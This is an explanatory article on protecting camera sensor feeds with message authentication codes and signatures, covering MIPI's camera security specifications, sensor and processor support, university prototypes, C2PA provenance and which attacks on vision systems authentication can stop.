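A device can detect a fake or altered camera feed if the sensor sends a message authentication code (MAC) with each frame and the processor rejects any frame whose MAC doesn't match. Makers of automotive camera chips have started to offer this. Some makers of ordinary cameras instead add a digital signature, which people outside the device can check.

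### How a sensor authenticates a frame

In *Cyber Security for CMOS Image Sensors* (2023), Fowler, Chen and Johnson, engineers at the sensor maker OmniVision, describe how a typical system works.

1. At start-up, the sensor sends the processor a certificate, which contains the sensor's public key and the manufacturer's signature.
2. The processor checks the signature with a public key from its own memory. A counterfeit sensor without a valid certificate fails here.
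3. The processor chooses a random session key, encrypts it with the sensor's public key and sends it to the sensor. Only the genuine sensor can decrypt it.
4. For each frame, the sensor computes a tag from the session key, the pixels and a number that it never uses twice with the same key.
5. The processor repeats the calculation on the data it receives and compares the two tags.
6. After a set number of frames, the processor issues a new session key.

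Suppose the number is a simple frame counter, and the sensor sends frame 5,001. An attacker on the cable brightens one pixel from 200 to 208 and recomputes the ordinary CSI-2 checksum, so the frame passes that check. The processor then computes the tag for the altered pixels, finds that it doesn't match the one the sensor sent, and rejects the frame. The attacker could only guess the right tag, and with a 16-byte tag the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2¹²⁸. The size of the change makes no difference, so a perturbation of one brightness level is as easy to detect as a blank picture.

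Suppose the attacker records frame 5,001 and its tag while the room is empty, and sends both again when an intruder arrives. The tag still matches the pixels and the frame number, but the processor has already accepted frame 8,999 and rejects any lower number. If the attacker changes the number to 9,000, the tag no longer matches, because it was calculated using the original number. A recording from before a restart also fails, because the chips have since agreed on a new key.

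The counter lets the processor detect a replay by remembering only the last value it has seen. Fowler and colleagues instead use a random number for each frame, which stops a replay only if the processor remembers every number it has seen under the current key.

In the typical system, only the sensor proves its identity, so an attacker can connect it to a different processor and collect its pictures. Fowler and colleagues propose mutual authentication, in which both chips send certificates and each contributes part of the material for the session keys. They limit the chance that an attacker on the link succeeds with a sum:

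p ≤ p_tag + p_exchange + p_random + p_sensor + p_processor

The four terms in the sum are the chances of forging a tag, breaking the encryption that protects the session key, predicting the random numbers, and extracting a key from the sensor or the processor through clues such as power consumption. Because the terms are added, a tag nobody can guess is of little use if a key leaks. Mutual authentication squares the chances of breaking the encryption and of predicting the random numbers, because the attacker needs both chips' contributions. A chance of one in a thousand becomes one in a million. The risk of extracting a key from either chip stays the same.

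Rejecting a frame also leaves the device without a picture. onsemi (2023), describing its own sensors, leaves the response to the system's processor. If the camera that controls a light treats a rejected frame as "no person", an attacker can keep the light off by corrupting every frame, without computing any perturbation. Switching the light on after several rejections would be safer.

Ordinary transmission errors also cause rejections. Fowler and colleagues give the example of a car camera that sends 10¹³ bits an hour over a link with one error in 10¹² bits, or about ten errors an hour. They calculate that an error-correcting code with two extra bytes for every 16 would reduce this to one uncorrected error in more than 73,000 years, assuming that errors are independent. The interference that Jiang and colleagues used can damage many neighbouring bits at once, so the code might not repair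 the damage.

### MIPI's camera security specifications

The MIPI Alliance has turned this procedure into a standard for CSI-2 cameras. MIPI Alliance (2024) announced its Camera Security Framework in October 2024 with three specifications, and added a fourth in December 2025:

- Camera Service Extensions (CSE) v2.0 adds MACs and optional encryption to the image data.
- Camera Security v1.0 lets the chips authenticate each other and agree on session keys. It uses SPDM, an existing protocol for computer hardware.
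- Camera Security Profiles v1.0 defines common sets of options, so that chips from different makers can work together.
- Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE) v1.0 protects the I2C commands to the sensor.

MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* had scheduled CCISE for early 2024, but it did not arrive until December 2025. Until then, the framework had a standard way to protect the pictures but none to protect the commands that change them. Protecting commands also adds a lot of data relative to their size. A command is usually a few bytes long, but Fowler and colleagues calculate that authenticated encryption raises the minimum to about 48 bytes.

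The framework offers two sets of algorithms, both based on the standard cipher AES. The "efficiency" set computes tags with AES-CMAC, without encryption, and is meant for sensors with little computing hardware, typically those producing less than 2 gigabits per second. The "performance" set, typically used above that rate, computes tags with AES-GMAC and can add AES-CTR encryption. A camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels of 12 bits at 30 frames per second produces about 0.75 gigabits per second, which is in the efficiency set's range. An 8-megapixel car camera at 60 frames per second produces about 6 gigabits per second, which is in the performance set's range.

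Pisipati and Elias, who work for the chip-design company Synopsys and for NVIDIA, explain in *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation* that the primary profiles don't include AES-CMAC. The minimum in those profiles is AES-GMAC with a 128-bit key and a 16-byte tag. A cheap sensor that offers only AES-CMAC might therefore not work with a processor that implements only the minimum.

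Manufacturers can also choose how often the sensor sends a tag. Of the two data formats, SEP allows a tag for every packet, while the simpler FSED allows only one per frame. With one tag per frame, the processor can't verify anything until the whole frame has arrived, so the software has to hold back the result until then.

In a car, sensor data may pass through several chips before reaching the processor. If each link has its own protection, an intermediate chip can alter the data before it computes a new tag. The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes end-to-end protection, in which the sensor computes the tag and the final processor checks it, so the chips in between don't need the key.

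The weakest options protect only part of the picture, or none of it. Pisipati and Elias list one variant that covers lines in a repeating pattern and another that covers blocks of pixels. Fowler and colleagues are critical of partial coverage in general. If the sensor selects a fraction c of the pixels at random and in secret, a change to one pixel escapes detection with probability 1 − c. If the attacker changes k pixels, the probability is roughly

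(1 − c)ᵏ

If authentication covers a tenth of the pixels, a change to one pixel goes undetected 90% of the time, but a change to 100 pixels goes undetected only about 0.003% of the time. An FGSM perturbation changes nearly every pixel, so even this partial coverage would almost certainly detect it.

A repeating pattern of covered lines is riskier, because an attacker who works it out can change only the uncovered lines. If the attacker can change half of the input values, FGSM keeps half of its effect on the linear person detector. A manufacturer that wants protection against adversarial perturbations should therefore cover the whole frame.

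The security handshake also delays start-up. According to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, a new option will halve the number of handshake operations needed before secure video can begin. MIPI scheduled the first updates for mid-2026 and the rest for later that year. Only MIPI members can obtain the security specifications, which makes it harder for outside researchers to examine them.

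### Sensors and processors

OMNIVISION (2025) announced the OX08D20, an 8-megapixel car sensor that supports CSE 2.0. The company planned to send out samples in November 2025 and start mass production in the last quarter of 2026. Sony's IMX828, another car sensor, has optional features for proving its identity, detecting altered images and authenticating control commands, according to OPLI's *IMX828 CMOS image sensor for automotive cameras with built-in MIPI A-PHY interface*. The list of these features doesn't mention CSE, so Sony may use its own method. The onsemi sensors also provide certificates and MACs, but the company described them in July 2023, nine months before MIPI published CSE v2.0.

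Processor support is harder to establish. NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Renesas and STMicroelectronics helped develop the framework, but their current chips may not be able to check a tag. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) presents a CSE 2.0 module from Synopsys, which is a circuit design that chip makers can build into a processor. A finished chip containing it may not be on the market yet. The module can apply different keys and settings to different sensors on the same link.

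Synopsys, the supplier, gives its speed as up to 60 gigabits per second on one type of physical connection and 26 on another, but doesn't publish the delay, power use or chip area alongside these figures. Pisipati and Elias checked the calculations in simulation, using sets of keys and data with known correct tags, and got the expected results. Such tests show that a design computes the right tags, but they don't measure its delay, power use or chip area, or test whether an attacker can get round the check.

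### What the prototypes measured

A university prototype gives some idea of the cost. For *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), researchers at Ritsumeikan University in Japan designed a MAC circuit for a 2-megapixel CMOS sensor. They chose HMAC, which builds a tag from a hash function H, a public formula that condenses data into a short value:

t = H(k₂, H(k₁, image))

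Here k₁ and k₂ are two versions of the secret key. This differs from MIPI's AES algorithms, so the circuit wouldn't work with a standard CSE processor.

The sensor derives its secret key from its pixels. Manufacturing leaves tiny, random differences between the transistors, and the sensor compares neighbouring pixels to turn these differences into bits. The bits are nearly the same each time but differ from one sensor to another. With this method, called a physically unclonable function (PUF), the sensor doesn't have to store a key permanently. Noise changes a few bits, so the sensor also sends correction data. In 620,000 simulated attempts, a simple error-correcting code failed to recover the key 476 times, and a stronger one never failed.

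However, the processor keeps a reference copy of the sensor's bits and can calculate the key from it. An attacker who reads that copy can forge tags without cloning the sensor's pixels.

The researchers estimated that the circuit would need 67,000 logic gates and occupy 0.86 square millimetres in an older manufacturing process. That is about 4.6% of the area of an array of 1920 by 1080 pixels, each 3 micrometres wide. The paper gives 3.6%, perhaps because it includes the rest of the chip. The researchers chose the hash function BLAKE2s, which needed about 21,000 gates. Hash functions designed for small devices were so slow that the sensor would have needed dozens of copies working in turn, with a total of 101,000 to 459,000 gates.

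The tag arrives one line after the image, a delay of about 31 microseconds for a 1,080-line image at 30 frames per second. This is negligible beside the hundreds of milliseconds that a small microcontroller may need to run a network. The researchers haven't yet built the MAC circuit into a sensor or measured its power use. They estimated its chip area with design software and used a separate programmable chip (an FPGA) to compute the tag in their demonstration.

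An earlier prototype, described in *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), had more trouble with speed. Jang placed an FPGA between a Sony camera module and a Raspberry Pi to compute an AES-CMAC tag. One frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels took about ten million clock cycles, or four per pixel. At 30 frames per second, the FPGA would have had to run at 300 MHz or more, which was too fast for this design. Jang concludes that general-purpose FPGAs can't authenticate high-resolution video in real time. The Ritsumeikan circuit processes each block of pixels before the next one arrives, which suggests that his conclusion is too broad and that his result is better evidence about his particular design.

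Jang's prototype also left the wires between the sensor and the FPGA unprotected. The FPGA computed the tag after the data had left the sensor, so an attacker could still have altered the pixels on those wires. The Raspberry Pi's receiver didn't support the packet types that CSI-2 reserves for custom data, so Jang had to label the tag as image data to send it.

Gao, Shen and Ren (2024), in *Sensor-based Vehicle Image Authentication*, make a tag by combining features extracted from the picture with physical differences between the pixels. The check tolerates small differences in the features so that harmless processing doesn't cause a rejection. This tolerance could be a weakness against FGSM, which also makes small changes. Gao and colleagues simulated the sensor's behaviour and report tests with altered images and false sources, but none with adversarial examples.

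### Signatures that outsiders can check

Only someone who holds the key can verify a MAC. The processor could have computed the same tag itself, so the tag can't prove to a court or a newspaper that it came from the camera. Giving them the key wouldn't help, since they could then forge tags too. A digital signature avoids this because the camera signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

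The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed records of how an image was made. A record can include the device, the time, later edits and a hash that reveals any change to the pixels. Sony, a member of the coalition's steering committee, offers a website where users can check whether one of its cameras took a photo or video, according to Sports Video Group's *Sony Electronics Launches Industry First Video-Compatible Camera Authenticity Solution for News Media* (2025).

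Jang's main objection to signing in ordinary software is that the program signs whatever pixels it receives. He points out that adapters that turn an HDMI video signal into a CSI-2 signal are openly on sale. An attacker could use one to feed generated video into a phone, and the phone would sign it as its own recording. *Signing Right Away* is a proposal to close this gap in four steps:

1. The sensor and the processor authenticate each other and set up an encrypted link with MACs and protection against replay.
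2. The processor checks and decrypts the data inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that the main operating system can't read.
3. Any further image processing takes place in the same area.
4. The protected software creates a C2PA record, signs it and releases only the signed picture.

The MIPI framework covers the first step and the check at the processor, but not the signature for outsiders. Jang's prototype covered even less, testing only the tag on the camera link. The signing, the C2PA record and the protected area are only stages in a development plan.

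A signature on the final picture doesn't necessarily protect the network on the device. If the network runs outside the protected area, an attacker can alter its copy of the image and leave the signed file untouched. An investigator could later run the same network on the signed file, and if the network then gave the right answer, something probably went wrong after the picture left the protected area.

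Signatures depend on the secrecy of the private key, and camera makers have failed to protect it before. Jang reports that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras and announced this in November 2010 and April 2011. Someone with such a key can sign any image, including one with an FGSM perturbation, and the signature will pass verification. Jang proposes creating a separate key for each device and never letting it leave the protected area. This limits the damage from one extraction, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite many ways to bypass such protected areas.

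Manufacturers can also revoke a stolen key. Fowler and colleagues suggest checking online whether a chip's certificate is still valid. A camera without a regular connection can't do this, so it may keep trusting a sensor whose key an attacker has stolen.

### Which attacks authentication can stop

The protection begins when the sensor computes the tag and ends when the processor checks it. The table applies this to the four entry points, assuming the tag covers the whole frame and the keys are secret.

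| Entry point | Example | Result with a MAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. The scene | Printed pattern, flickering lamp | The sensor computes a valid tag for the altered picture |
| B. The sensor's analogue or power circuits | Stripes through the power supply | Same as A if the change comes before the tag |
| B. Control commands | False exposure setting | The image tag is valid; CCISE can reject the command |
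| C. The link | Changed pixels, old frames, substituted sensor | The processor rejects the data |
| D. Memory after the check | FGSM or PGD on the network's input | The tag has no effect |

Authentication at C can also hinder an attacker who is still preparing an attack. A processor that accepts data only from a genuine sensor would reject the images that Huckelberry and colleagues' imitation camera sends to train a surrogate model. The attacker could still show the real camera pictures on a monitor, but the lens, lighting and sensor would alter them. An attacker who can read the network out of the device's memory doesn't need these queries.

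Ideguchi's list of requirements for car sensors has similar limits. It calls for secure communication to counter altered data on the link, and proof of identity to counter counterfeit sensors. Neither a MAC nor a signature can recover a scene that the sensor failed to record, and for a bright light that blinds the camera, he lists only "availability support", with a question mark.

The MIPI framework also covers radar and lidar sensors that send their data over CSI-2. A tag would stop an attacker on the cable from changing the radar samples, but it wouldn't stop a false echo, which reaches the antenna before the sensor computes the tag. The four specifications don't cover the usual digital microphone connections. Speech at 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample produces only 0.26 megabits per second, almost 3,000 times less than the 2-megapixel camera above, so there would be little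 data to tag, but the microphone would need a circuit to compute the tag and a safe place for the key. The tag also wouldn't stop the music that kept the Amazon Echo from detecting its wake word, because the microphone would pick up the music before the tag was computed.

The evidence that authentication stops FGSM and PGD perturbations on the link comes from how MACs are designed, not from trials with these attacks. The Ritsumeikan researchers came closest to such a trial. They injected precomputed adversarial changes into a camera link without a MAC, and all 50 stop-sign images were classified as "speed limit 60 km/h". To test the MAC, they instead blacked out 100 lines of an image and, separately, used a different sensor, and the system detected both. Jang, Fowler and colleagues, and MIPI's public documents don't report a test with FGSM or PGD inputs either.

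The missing trial matters less here than it would for software that searches the picture itself for signs of tampering, because such software may catch one kind of perturbation and miss another. A sound MAC gives a different tag for any change to the data it covers, however the attacker computed it. A trial on a complete device would still be worthwhile because it could reveal mistakes in the surrounding software. For example, the program might start the network before the check has finished, or record the failure and use the frame anyway.
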